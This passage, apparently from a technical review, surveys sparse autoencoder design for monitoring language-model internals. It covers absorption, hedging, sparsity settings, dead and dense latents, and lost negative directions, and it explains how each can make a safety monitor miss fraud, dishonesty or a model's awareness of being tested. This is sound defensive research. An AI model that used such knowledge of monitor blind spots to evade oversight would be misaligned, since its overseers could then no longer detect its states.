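Absorption can also be partial. In one test, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, and the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00 when both were present. In another test, where the general feature varied in strength, its latent fired at only 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and not at all when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. A threshold of 0.3 would have removed the 0.22 activation as well.

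### First letters in Gemma 2 2B

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's earlier collection of JumpReLU SAEs. They studied the first letters of words, which suit the purpose because anyone can check the right answer, and a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:" shows whether the model can give it. They trained a probe for each letter and picked the latent whose encoder direction best matched the probe.

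One latent in layer 3 looked like a good detector of words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent specific to that word fired instead. The "short" latent's cosine similarity with the S probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero made the model much less likely to answer S. Removing the S direction from the latent first eliminated this effect, so the model was using that component to spell the word.

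They then counted the tokens on which a probe found the letter, the main latents were inactive, and one other latent clearly carried the letter. They found such cases in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs on smaller models. The rate rose with dictionary width and fell as L0 increased. The true rate is probably higher, because the count leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the letter.

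The letter latents also had high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reproduced this tradeoff in SynthSAEBench. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, though no SAE matched the probes. But rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0, so no single setting suited every letter.

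Absorption is hard to spot in a monitor because the general latent is usually right when it fires. A high average recall can also hide it. If 5 per cent of the labelled harmful examples involve fraud, a latent that misses all of them and nothing else still has a recall of 95 per cent. For known kinds of harm, measuring recall separately for each one would reveal which kinds the latent misses, and adding the fraud latent to the monitor would catch the missing fraud examples.

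### Seven designs on one benchmark

Karvonen and colleagues compared designs more systematically for SAEBench. They trained more than 200 SAEs on the same data, with L0 from 20 to 1,000 and dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. The designs were ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and P-annealing, a variant of the L1 design.

Their absorption score includes partial and shared absorption. For each token, they measure how much of the letter's probe direction comes from the main latents ($M$) and how much from other latents that make up for a shortfall ($A$). The score is

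$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

so a token scores 0.9 if the main latent supplies a tenth of the letter's direction and the "short" latent the rest. The benchmark averages this over all tokens where the probe is correct.

Two other tests are relevant here. One-latent probing picks the single best latent for a concept, such as a profession or a language, and trains a classifier on it. The other test, spurious correlation removal, deals with concepts that accompany one another. It trains a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on text where all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The researchers then switch off the latents most closely linked to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession in balanced text. These are the main results for Gemma 2 2B with the largest dictionaries:

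| Test | Comparison of designs | Effect of L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Matryoshka least, ReLU most | Less absorption at high L0 |
| One-latent probing | Matryoshka best at typical L0, ReLU best overall above 200 | Often best at moderate L0 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst | Often best at moderate L0 |

Absorption increased with dictionary width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka. Better reconstruction did not reliably mean less absorption. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK reconstructed activations best and Matryoshka came fifth, and P-annealing had less absorption than Gated despite worse reconstruction.

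ReLU had the most absorption but the best probing score, possibly because the probing test averages each latent over a passage of up to 128 tokens, so a latent can miss some tokens and still identify the passage. A monitor that checks each token separately would miss the concept at those tokens. The probing scores also fell within a narrow range, so they are weak evidence of which design is better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines how far such scores can be trusted.

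### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption requires a latent for each of the two concepts. If the dictionary has room for only one, that latent tends to blend them. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging and attributes it to the reconstruction error.

Suppose 30 per cent of tokens are harmful without fraud, 10 per cent involve fraud, and the SAE has a single latent that uses one direction for both encoding and decoding. If this direction is tilted from $h$ towards $f$ by an angle $\varphi$, the average squared error is

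$$0.3 \sin^2\varphi + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\varphi)$$

A pure "harmful" latent ($\varphi = 0$) has an error of 0.10, while the lowest error, 0.07, occurs when $\varphi$ is about 17 degrees. Blending in some of the fraud direction makes the reconstruction slightly worse on other harmful tokens but much better on fraud tokens. Chanin and colleagues found that an L1 penalty does not prevent this blending, because fraud never occurs without harm, so the blended latent fires no more often than a pure one.

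In experiments with one latent and two true features, the latent represented the first feature correctly if the two occurred independently. If the features tended not to occur together, the latent also included a negative component of the second. If they merely tended to occur together, a strong L1 penalty kept the latent from mixing in the second feature, which would have made it fire on extra tokens.

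| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Latents for the two concepts | Both have one | Only one has one |
| Relation between the concepts | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Worse when the dictionary is | Wider | Narrower |
| General latent's score on the specific case | Too low | Too high |

The last row applies when one concept implies the other. Negative blending has the opposite effect and is more worrying for monitoring. For example, if harmful intent rarely appears in recipes, the harmful-intent latent might include a negative component along the recipe direction. Instructions for poisoning a meal would then score too low.

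To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both it and a copy without them. If an old latent had been blending in a concept that now had its own latent, its decoder direction should shift along the new latent's. They subtracted the shift expected from random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was most severe in dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents, but some remained at 65,536. Hedging was greater with BatchTopK than with the L1 design, possibly because the L1 penalty discourages positive blends. In a test with one added latent, the new latent detected links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most detected "rel", an attribute that web pages use for these and other links.

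### Too few active latents

A dictionary with a latent for every concept can still blend concepts if too few latents may fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) showed this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five true features, of which two were active on average. One feature was correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2, meaning that two latents fired per input on average, learned every feature correctly. Another SAE started from this correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from the solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the correlated feature, with the same sign as the correlation. When the features were uncorrelated, the SAE did not blend them.

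The cause is much the same as in a narrow dictionary. When the quota leaves out an active feature, a latent that already contains some of that feature reduces the resulting error. In a larger test with 50 features, about 11 were active at a time. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an average squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary with the correct directions had 4.88. Choosing between them by reconstruction error at equal L0 would have meant rejecting the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved for a simple case that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low, so training moves away from it.

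An L0 above the true value also caused blending but did less damage. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 did not fully recover.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so the researchers propose an indirect test. Latents that blend the same concepts point in more similar directions, and the average similarity between all pairs of decoder directions captures this:

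$$c_{\text{dec}} = \text{average of } |\cos(d_i, d_j)| \text{ over all pairs } i < j$$

An engineer trains SAEs at several L0 values and looks for the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$. In the 50-feature test, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. JumpReLU SAEs followed broadly the same pattern, and with Anthropic's training method their L0 settled near 11 over a wide range of penalties. This suggests that the right sparsity is easier to find with a learned threshold than with a quota, at least on simple data.

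Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and SAEs near this point were best at detecting labelled concepts with a small group of latents. In another layer of Gemma, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had similar decoder directions at low L0 and both detected concepts poorly, but at high L0 JumpReLU detected them much better than BatchTopK. The researchers suspect that BatchTopK's global threshold becomes too low for some latents while it is still too high for others, and that JumpReLU avoids this by using a separate threshold for each latent. They did not test plain TopK but expect it to behave like BatchTopK.

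The evidence from language models is weaker than the evidence from synthetic data because nobody can check a language model's true features directly. Blending would explain both the similar directions and the poor detection, but other faults could contribute. The paper recommends $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out an L0 that is far too low. On one layer of Gemma, its minimum was too broad to identify a best L0.

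They also made what they call a cursory search of Neuronpedia, a website that hosts published SAEs, and found that an L0 below 100 was very common, even for large models. They conclude that most SAEs in use have too few active latents. That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence, since the best L0 may vary with the model, the layer and the width of the dictionary. It also seems to conflict with the letter experiments, where F1 peaked at an L0 of 100 or less, and with Karvonen and colleagues' advice to use an L0 of 50 to 150. But the letter experiments scored one latent at a time, and a higher L0 lowers the precision of a single latent. A classifier that combines several latents can offset some of their false alarms, so the best L0 may depend on whether a monitor uses one latent or several.

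### What nested training repairs

A Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption through its nested loss. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name Lily. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, Lily had its own latent, and the matching general latent no longer fired on the name. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a Lily latent and a general latent that still fired on the name. The general latent comes early in the dictionary, and the loss requires the early latents to reconstruct Lily without the later ones.

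A larger Matryoshka SAE, tested on Gemma 2 2B, had 65,536 latents in five nested dictionaries, the smallest with 2,048. At an L0 of 40, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per letter on average, compared with three for BatchTopK. But it explained 70 per cent of the variance, compared with 72 per cent for BatchTopK, and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

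Hedging is a less visible drawback of Matryoshka SAEs. The smallest nested dictionary behaves like a narrow SAE, and its 2,048 latents put it well within the range where Chanin and colleagues found the most hedging. They note that hedging and absorption push the general latent's encoder in opposite directions, so the two errors can partly cancel. Their balanced version gives the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss, with each counting 0.75 times as much as the next larger one. On Gemma 2 2B, it did better than both an ordinary SAE and the standard Matryoshka SAE on several tests, including probing, and absorption stayed low. However, one weight cannot balance every pair of concepts, and both errors remained.

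The protection also depends on where a latent sits in the dictionary. The loss encourages a general latent to keep firing only if its block comes before the specific latent's block. In Bussmann and colleagues' SAE, more than half of the latents are in the last block, where nothing in the loss prevents one from absorbing another. "Harmful" is more general than "fraud", but it may still be too rare in ordinary web text to be placed in an early block. First letters are far more common, so the drop from 0.49 to 0.05 may overstate the benefit for safety concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training does not guarantee the same useful latents across runs or sparsity levels. A monitor may therefore need rechecking whenever the SAE is retrained.

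### How much the activation function matters

In the Matryoshka comparison, both SAEs used the BatchTopK rule, the same model and the same L0, but changing the loss cut absorption by about 90 per cent. The activation function alone therefore can't account for most of the absorption. Absorption and hedging both disappeared in the synthetic tests when the features were independent, so related concepts are necessary for both, and engineers can't remove relations like the one between fraud and harm from language.

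The activation function affects how severe the problem is and what form it takes. ReLU with an L1 penalty had the most absorption on SAEBench but less hedging than BatchTopK. JumpReLU's separate thresholds seem to help at high L0 but not when L0 is too low.

A wider dictionary has less hedging but more absorption, so changing the width cannot solve both problems. Raising L0 from a low value reduces both absorption and blending, but causes more false alarms from single latents. For someone choosing among published dictionaries without nested training, each dictionary's L0 and width may therefore matter more than whether it uses JumpReLU or TopK.

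## Latents that never fire and latents that almost always fire

The stated width of a dictionary can mislead because some of its latents may be dead, meaning they never fire. Gao and colleagues point out that the largest dictionary Templeton and colleagues trained in 2024 had 34 million latents, but only about 12 million were alive. Dense latents, at the other extreme, fire on a large share of all tokens, usually more than 10 per cent. They take up places in the list of active latents on many tokens, and their meaning is often hard to determine.

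### How latents die

A latent learns only from tokens on which it fires. When its activation is zero, small changes to its encoder or decoder direction don't affect the reconstruction, so those directions get no gradient. If the latent never fires, its directions stop changing, and it can start firing again only if something else in the SAE changes, such as the offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ that all latents share.

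An L1 penalty pushes every positive activation down with the same force, so a latent stays active only if the reconstruction error pushes back at least as hard. Early in training, the directions are nearly random and few latents reduce the error much, so a strong penalty can drive all of a latent's scores below zero before it has learned a concept. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) notes that such a penalty, taken alone, is lowest when every activation is zero. Raising the penalty slowly helps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had no trouble with dead latents in their L1 SAEs as long as they raised the penalty gradually over the first third of training. Gated SAEs apply the L1 penalty to their gate scores, so their gates can close for the same reason.

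In a JumpReLU SAE, the threshold can rise too far. In the earlier single-latent calculation, a penalty of 0.5 per active latent led to a threshold of 1.0. If the latent's concept never produces a score above 0.8, the threshold rises above all its scores and the latent stops firing. The original training recipe then can't correct the mistake, because it adjusts the threshold only when scores fall near it and updates the latent's encoder only on tokens where the latent fires.

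A TopK latent can die even though its score is often positive, because $k$ others always score higher. Only the selected latents are trained, so the dead latent doesn't change. BatchTopK selects the highest scores across a batch instead of for each token, but *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that BatchTopK does not help underused latents.

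Much of this can happen before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced many deaths to the average model activation, $\mu$. At the start of training the offsets are zero, so a latent with encoder direction $w_i$ has the pre-activation

$$p_i = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every token. If it is large and negative, no token can lift the score above zero. If it is large and positive, the latent wins a place on every token, whatever the text is about. The outcome depends on $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each number in the activation. For random starting directions and a check on 100,000 tokens, Simon and colleagues derived the approximate shares

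$$P(\text{score never positive}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right), \qquad P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $t_k$ is the point that a share $k/n$ of a normal distribution exceeds, for $n$ latents. With 64 places for 8,192 latents, $t_k$ is 2.42. At $\gamma = 5$, about 20 per cent of latents never have a positive score, and about 94 per cent never win a place. The researchers checked 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models. The layers with higher $\gamma$ generally had more dead latents at the start, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 for the two kinds of death.

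Many of these latents recover. In synthetic tests, those that were dead only because other latents scored higher revived within about 200,000 training steps, as the other latents' activations shrank. Those with permanently negative scores could not revive until $b_{\text{dec}}$ had learned the average activation. When $\gamma$ was 30 or more, 75 to 90 per cent of all latents were still dead after two million steps.

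### Ways to revive them

Resampling, the oldest remedy, periodically gives dead latents new weights that point towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues report that Gated SAEs needed resampling with the original loss, but not with a modified sparsity penalty. New weights may not be enough if a latent keeps its old threshold. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, at one site in a small language model, a signed variant of the Gated design trained stably only when resampling also reset the thresholds.

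Most TopK and BatchTopK SAEs now use an auxiliary loss instead. It takes the dead latents with the highest scores on a token and asks them to rebuild what the live latents missed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \big\|(x - \hat{x}) - W_{\text{dec}}\, z^{\text{dead}}\big\|_2^2$$

Here $z^{\text{dead}}$ contains the scores of the selected dead latents and zeros for the rest. The main loss includes this term at a small weight, such as 1/32, so dead latents get a gradient again. But the usual version first applies a ReLU to the scores, so a latent whose score is always negative still gets no gradient. Simon and colleagues found that the auxiliary loss helped mainly by keeping the scores of failing latents from dropping below zero, and that it did little for latents whose scores started below zero.

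Gao and colleagues used the auxiliary loss and also initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent starts out detecting the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. If the two directions were unrelated, a latent that fires would mostly add error, and training could easily lower the loss by silencing it.

Simon and colleagues' remedy is to start $b_{\text{dec}}$ at the centre of the model activations, which removes the constant term from every score. On AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, centring cut the share of latents that were dead at the start from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent. Centring fails when nearly all the variance lies in a few directions, because only latents along those directions score high enough to be selected. Rescaling the data to give all directions equal variance fixed those cases.

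### How many latents are dead

These figures from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. In Gao and colleagues' tests, up to 90 per cent of latents died when nothing was done to prevent it. With the auxiliary loss and the encoder initialised as the transpose of the decoder, only 7 per cent of the 16 million latents in their GPT-4 SAE were dead. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B and found few dead latents in either JumpReLU SAEs or TopK SAEs with the auxiliary loss.

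*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports a more recent series of results for SAEs with a fixed quota, using text embeddings from a medical search task. Each embedding represents a whole passage as one vector. The table lists these results alongside those of Simon and colleagues and of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

| Design | Model or data | Latents | L0 | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | SynthSAEBench | 4,096 | 15–45 | None, with a gradual penalty |
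| JumpReLU | SynthSAEBench | 4,096 | 15–45 | Few, after tuning |
| BatchTopK | SynthSAEBench | 4,096 | 15–45 | More at 15 than at higher L0 |
| TopK | Several language models | 8,192 | 64 | None in the best runs |
| TopK | AlphaFold3 | 8,192 | 64 | 72% |
| Fixed quota | Gemini embeddings | 9,216 | 64 | 29%, or 0.4% with auxiliary loss |
| Fixed quota | Gemini embeddings | 9,216 | 128 | 14%, or 2% with auxiliary loss |
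| Fixed quota | Gemini embeddings | 9,216 | 256 | 4% |
| Fixed quota | BGE embeddings | 3,072 | 64 | 5% |

A larger quota leaves fewer latents dead because more of them fire on each input. The data matter at least as much as the design. Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs without any dead latents on every language model they tried, so an engineer who finds many dead latents in a language-model dictionary should suspect the training recipe first.

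The number of latents counted as dead also depends on the sample size. Simon and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never fired on 100,000 held-out examples, while Gao and colleagues used 10 million tokens. A latent that perfectly detects a concept occurring once per million tokens has a 90 per cent chance of not firing on 100,000 tokens, and almost no chance of not firing on 10 million. The remedies for dead latents could damage such a latent. If training treats a latent as dead after 256,000 examples without firing, a common setting, this one would be treated as dead about 77 per cent of the time. The auxiliary loss would then train it to reconstruct unrelated errors, and resampling would erase it. This danger follows from the arithmetic, but none of these studies measured it.

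### Dead latents and lost concepts

The best evidence that dead latents reduce the number of concepts a dictionary captures comes from ESM3, a model of protein sequences. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one latent with an F1 above 0.7. An ordinary TopK dictionary with 8,192 latents captured 73. A centred dictionary captured 127 at the same width, and 100 with only 2,048 latents.

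Dead latents are probably only part of the reason the ordinary dictionary captured fewer concepts. In a similar run on the same layer, about 75 per cent of its latents died. At that rate, the dictionary with 8,192 latents would have had about 2,000 live ones, as many as the small centred dictionary, yet it captured fewer concepts. The average activation had apparently degraded the surviving latents too. A large share of dead latents is therefore also a reason to distrust the live ones.

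An SAE can have few dead latents and still cover features poorly. On SynthSAEBench, the matching-pursuit SAEs never had a dead latent and the L1 SAEs had none with a gradual penalty, yet these two designs had the lowest F1. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a matching-pursuit SAE that had only two dead latents but recovered the true features less well than the paper's own method. At least three quarters of SynthSAEBench's features lack their own latent even if every latent is alive, and the 200 or so dead latents in the untuned JumpReLU SAE would increase the number of such features by less than 2 per cent. Those 200 features could still matter, since a dictionary with too few latents tends to miss the rarest and weakest features.

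The Feature Choice SAE in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* guarantees that no latent is dead by giving each latent a quota of tokens to fire on in every batch, instead of giving each token a quota of latents. But a concept that appears once per million tokens is absent from nearly every batch. In those batches, a latent for that concept would have to fire on something else, and a monitor would raise a false alarm each time.

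Reconstruction error also does not show whether revived latents have learned anything useful. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports 286 dead latents in a BatchTopK SAE trained without the auxiliary loss and none with it, yet reconstruction was about equally good. The revived latents may represent rare concepts that hardly affect the average error, or they may only represent concepts that other latents already cover.

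### Concepts that are active on most tokens

A sparse code suits concepts that are usually absent. JumpReLU training adds the same penalty each time a latent fires, however strongly it fires, so a latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much penalty as 50 latents that each fire on 1 per cent. It has to reduce the reconstruction error a good deal to offset that penalty.

In Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues' dictionaries, TopK and JumpReLU had more latents that fired on over 10 per cent of tokens than Gated did. These were always less than 0.06 per cent of all latents, but in a dictionary of 131,000, 0.06 per cent is about 79 latents. If each fires on at least a tenth of tokens, they make up at least about eight of the latents active on an average token.

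Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense latents reflect something in the model, although researchers had long suspected they were a by-product of training. Working on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, they removed the directions spanned by a trained SAE's dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents either.

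In both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, most latents that fired on over 30 per cent of tokens came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Some tracked the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or document. Others distinguished words such as nouns and verbs from function words, or made the next token more likely to begin with a certain letter. One pair tracked the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing its direction reduced that uncertainty.

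The kind of latent most relevant to monitoring had no fixed meaning. In the middle layers, some pairs of latents fired over long stretches of text, and the active one switched when the topic changed. One pair separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers strengthened one latent in such a pair while the model wrote, then asked another language model which latent's examples the new text resembled. This judge found 2 to 5 per cent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same document, but 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other documents. If a pair like this separated deception from honesty in one conversation, an engineer could not assume that it would do so in the next.

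Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some are noisy blends of sparse concepts. Even where the model has dense concepts, the latents may together span the directions of those concepts without any single latent matching one of them.

### One direction that dominates

In many models, one direction carries most of the variance, largely because of a few very large values on certain tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examined ten language models in which this direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layer. A single latent could represent this direction, but the TopK SAEs spread most of it over 38 to 106 latents, and retraining with a different random seed produced a different set.

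Suppose two latents each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the dominant direction, and their remaining parts point in opposite directions and cancel. To rebuild a signal of strength 1 along that direction, each must fire at 1, for a total activation of 2. A latent aligned with the signal needs an activation of only 1, so the L1 penalty favours it. TopK does not penalise the size of activations, so it creates no such preference.

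The researchers ranked latents by how much worse the model's predictions became without them, and checked whether the top 50 reappeared in a second training run. On GPT-2, 5.5 per cent reappeared for TopK, 11 per cent for Gated, 11.5 per cent for JumpReLU and 17.5 per cent for BatchTopK, compared with 100 per cent for L1. On the two Gemma 2 models, where the direction was less dominant, most of the top latents reappeared under every design.

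On tokens with the enormous values, the TopK SAEs for three models used about 63 of their 64 places for latents at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction, so a monitor could read almost nothing else there. The damage also didn't show in the total explained variance. The SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut the error outside that direction by about a third for that model, but by less than 5 per cent for the others.

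### A penalty on frequent firing

In a March 2025 update that also reported a test on harmful intent, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to remove dense latents from JumpReLU SAEs. The usual L0 penalty depends only on the average firing rate, so it is indifferent between one latent that fires constantly and many that fire rarely. They replaced it with

$$\lambda \sum_i \omega_i \left(1 + \frac{\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

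where $\omega_i$ is the share of tokens in a batch on which latent $i$ fires, and $\omega_0$ is the rate at which the extra charge becomes important. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, a latent that fires on 1 per cent of tokens costs 1.1 times the usual price, and one that fires on 50 per cent costs six times the usual price. If five latents each covered a different fifth of the second latent's tokens, they would cost only a third as much in total. The penalty thus rewards an SAE for dividing a frequent concept into pieces.

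The researchers trained dictionaries with 131,000 latents on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty largely eliminated the dense latents, left the other firing rates about the same and slightly worsened the reconstruction. Average interpretability scores showed no clear pattern when every latent counted equally. When latents were weighted by how often they fired, the new SAEs tended to score better than standard JumpReLU, especially at high L0, although Gated seemed to do best at low L0.

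A reader objected that the dense latents might accurately represent frequent concepts, in which case splitting them would improve the scores but make the dictionary less faithful to the model. The researchers agreed this was plausible and did not recommend the penalty as an improvement. Sun and colleagues' retraining experiment, published a few months later, strengthens the objection. The objection also applies to Gemma Scope 2, whose training discourages frequent firing.

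### Personas and awareness of being tested

Some states that a safety monitor might look for, such as a persona the model has adopted or its awareness of being tested, could last a whole conversation. None of these studies examined such a state, so what follows is prediction.

How often the state occurs in the SAE's training text should matter more than how long it lasts. A persona that fills every token of a few conversations is still rare overall, and the sparsity rules treat it like any other rare concept. A nearly constant state, present on 99.99 per cent of tokens, contributes only as much variance as an equally strong one present on 0.01 per cent. A state present on every token contributes none, so the offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ would absorb it completely and no latent would show it.

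When a state is present on 90 per cent of tokens, the solution with the lowest L0 penalty is to build the state into the offset and use a latent with the opposite direction for the exceptions. That latent fires on 10 per cent of tokens instead of 90, so it incurs a ninth of the penalty. Training might not find this solution. If it did, an engineer looking for a latent that fires when the model represents the conversation as a likely test would find only one that fires when it doesn't. A penalty on firing frequency would favour this solution even more, or split the state into several latents that each cover part of the conversation.

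A threshold could also hide a faint state that lasts across many tokens. Suppose awareness of a test adds 0.3 to a latent's score on every token, interference varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the threshold is 1.0. Only about two tokens in 10,000 would pass. But if the interference were independent from token to token, the average raw score over 400 tokens would have a standard deviation of only about 0.01, so the 0.3 would be easy to detect. Interference in real text is probably not independent, so averaging would help less. Even so, a monitor for a lasting state should probably average the pre-activations or use a probe on the averaged model activation, because averaging the latents after the threshold cannot recover the scores it removed.

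## Concepts with two opposite directions

The opposite pairs among Gemma's dense latents follow from a restriction that all five standard designs share: a latent can output zero or a positive number, but never a negative one. Suppose a model represents honesty along one direction, so that honest statements move the model activation 2 units one way and dishonest statements move it 2 units the other way. A latent that points towards honesty then has a score of 2 on honest statements and −2 on dishonest ones, and the activation function turns the −2 into zero. The latent also outputs zero on text that is neither, so its silence can't distinguish a lie from a recipe. To register dishonesty, the dictionary needs a second latent that points the other way. (Honesty is only an illustration here, and none of the experiments below tested it.)

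### When a dictionary splits an axis and when it loses one side

Splitting an axis takes up two latents but doesn't raise L0, because only one of the two fires on a given token. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* works out the cost in width. If a share $p$ of all features belongs to opposite pairs, and an ordinary dictionary needs $H$ latents, a dictionary with signed latents needs only

$$H_{\pm} = H\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right)$$

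If 10 per cent of features come in opposite pairs, 32,768 ordinary latents represent the same features as about 31,130 signed ones. Ordinary latents therefore waste little capacity unless opposite pairs are common, and a dictionary that has both latents for a pair can detect either direction.

In theory, an L1 dictionary with enough latents should learn both directions. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, solved the single-axis case exactly. When the penalty is small, the best offset is the median of the data, and each side of the median that contains data gets one latent. If most tokens are neutral, some honest and a few dishonest, the median is neutral and the best dictionary has two latents with opposite directions. It never needs a third, even if one side includes a separate cluster of very strong cases. One latent is enough only if more than half of the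 tokens sit at one end of the axis, because the offset then represents that end. This could happen with a persona present on most tokens. With a larger penalty, a side whose strength never exceeds $\lambda$ gets no latent.

Dictionaries for real models contain pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions, but mainly for concepts that are active much of the time. Sun and colleagues scored each latent by how nearly opposite its closest counterpart was, in both encoder and decoder direction, and rarer latents tended to score lower. One pair tracked the model's uncertainty, and the combined reading of its two latents correlated strongly with that uncertainty, so someone who monitors both latents can still follow the whole axis. Rare latents may score low because many rare concepts, such as a particular bridge, have no opposite, but they would also score low if the dictionary had lost the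 other side of an axis.

Synthetic data can show which of these has happened. The *Sign-Aware* researchers, who work at Amazon Web Services, built vectors of 512 numbers from 128 axes. Each axis was active 5 per cent of the time, on its positive side in 70 per cent of those cases, and its negative values were also weaker on average. They then calculated the factor by which the SAE's reading has to be multiplied to best match the true strength on each side. A factor of 1 means the reading was right, and a factor near or below zero means it was useless. These are the results at one sparsity penalty:

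| Design | Latents | Factor, positive side | Factor, negative side |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 128 | 0.77 | −1.55 |
| ReLU with L1 | 256 | 0.89 | −2.09 |
| Gated | 128 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Gated | 256 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Sign-aware gated | 128 | 1.04 | 1.06 |

With one latent per axis, the Gated SAE partly captured the positive side and lost the negative one. With two per axis, it captured both and matched the reconstruction quality of the signed design, which used half as many latents. The L1 design failed on the negative side even when it had enough latents, which the researchers attribute to both shrinkage and non-negativity. The side that disappeared was the rarer and weaker one, which contributes less to the reconstruction error. For an honesty axis in ordinary text, the lost side would probably be dishonesty.

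Opposite features also help explain the silent latents in Bal's synthetic model, where some pairs of features pointed in opposite directions along the same line. Bal matched features to latents by cosine similarity and ignored the sign, as researchers commonly do, so a latent that pointed exactly opposite to a feature counted as a perfect match. For five such pairs, the matched latent never fired for the feature, and switching it off had no effect. Pushing the activation along the latent's direction still controlled the feature precisely, so the latent could be used to steer the feature but not to monitor it. Another latent may have fired for the feature, since the matching method picks only one, so an auditor should keep the sign of the cosine similarity and look for a latent in each direction.

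### AbsTopK

The simplest remedy is to let latents be negative. In the penalty view of activation functions, this means removing the infinite price on negative activations from the TopK rule. The result is AbsTopK, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in October 2025:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if } |p_i| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest absolute scores on this token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

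Token A in the earlier example had pre-activations of 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and −2.5. With $k = 2$, TopK outputs 3.0, 1.2, 0 and 0, while AbsTopK outputs 3.0, 0, 0 and −2.5. If the four decoder directions are at right angles and the pre-activations are accurate, TopK leaves a squared error of $0.9^2 + 2.5^2 = 7.06$ and AbsTopK leaves $1.2^2 + 0.9^2 = 2.25$. But a TopK dictionary might also contain a fifth latent that points opposite to the fourth and has a pre-activation of 2.5. TopK would then keep that latent and leave the same error as AbsTopK. AbsTopK also sets the second latent to zero, whereas TopK kept it in the original example. If the second latent detected harmful intent, switching to AbsTopK would have caused a monitor to miss that intent.

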